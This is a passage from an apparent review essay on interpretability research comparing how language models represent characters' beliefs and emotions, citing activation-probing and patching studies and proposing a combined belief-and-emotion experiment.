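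A signal that can change an answer may still have little influence on ordinary answers. In Yeo and Jaidka's scenarios, models gave almost no weight to who was responsible.

### Unstated feelings and whose feelings they are

Models also represent emotions that a text only implies. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and averaged its activations to find a direction for each. In one test, they gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. The message named no emotion, but the emotion signals changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, so the model was responding to what the number meant.

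These signals follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and don't keep a continuous record of how any one character feels. To recover a particular person's feelings, the model can use attention to look back at the part of the text where those feelings came up. A question about how one of several characters feels may therefore need a lookup much like the one for Carla's coffee. Tak and colleagues used descriptions that were each labelled with one person's emotion, which would have made this lookup easy or unnecessary.

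Other studies examine the emotion a model expresses in its own writing, which is a different task from working out what a character feels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, found that the activations of Llama-3.2-3B separate by emotion from layer 9 onward, and that changing certain components makes its replies express a chosen emotion more than 99% of the time. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotion information spread redundantly across many layers, so the few layers that Tak and colleagues identified may not be the only ones involved. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the layer where a classifier reads an emotion best differs from the layer where changing the activations has the most effect.

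### Comparing the two routes

These findings appear to support the multi-step explanation. A model uses three linked lookups spread over dozens of layers to find a belief that depends on what someone saw, while a small model collects the clues to an emotion in about three layers.

The number of layers is misleading, though, because the models differ so much in size. Beliefs hardly take longer than emotions when measured, roughly, as a share of each model's layers. In Llama-3-70B, information about the drink reaches the last token around layer 56 of 80 (70%), while in Llama-3.2-1B, the emotion settles at layer 10 of 16 (63%).

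The number of steps found also depends on what the researchers were looking for. Prakash and colleagues proposed a sequence of steps and designed a patch to test each one. Tak and colleagues looked for the layers where the emotion appears, which could miss several smaller steps inside those layers. Two of the three lookups for a belief only connect a name with a word in the story, and a question about one of two people's feelings could require such lookups too.

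Neither project explains why models get more belief questions wrong. Prakash and colleagues patched only stories that the model answered correctly, and Tak and colleagues analysed only descriptions where the model agreed with the person who had felt the emotion. The clearest signs of what goes wrong come from the pushes that improved Mistral's answers and from the models' tendency to answer with what is true instead of what the character believes. Like the FANToM results, both suggest that models make these errors because the facts interfere rather than because of the number of steps.

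A fairer comparison would ask one model both kinds of question about the same story. For example, Nadia could be walking to platform 2 with two minutes to spare, unaware that her train now leaves from platform 9. The model would be asked which platform she thinks the train leaves from and how she feels. A researcher could then patch the model so that it answers "platform 9" to the belief question and check whether its answer about her feelings changes from calm to worried. If it does, the model uses the belief to work out the emotion, so its path to the emotion must be at least as long as its path to the belief.
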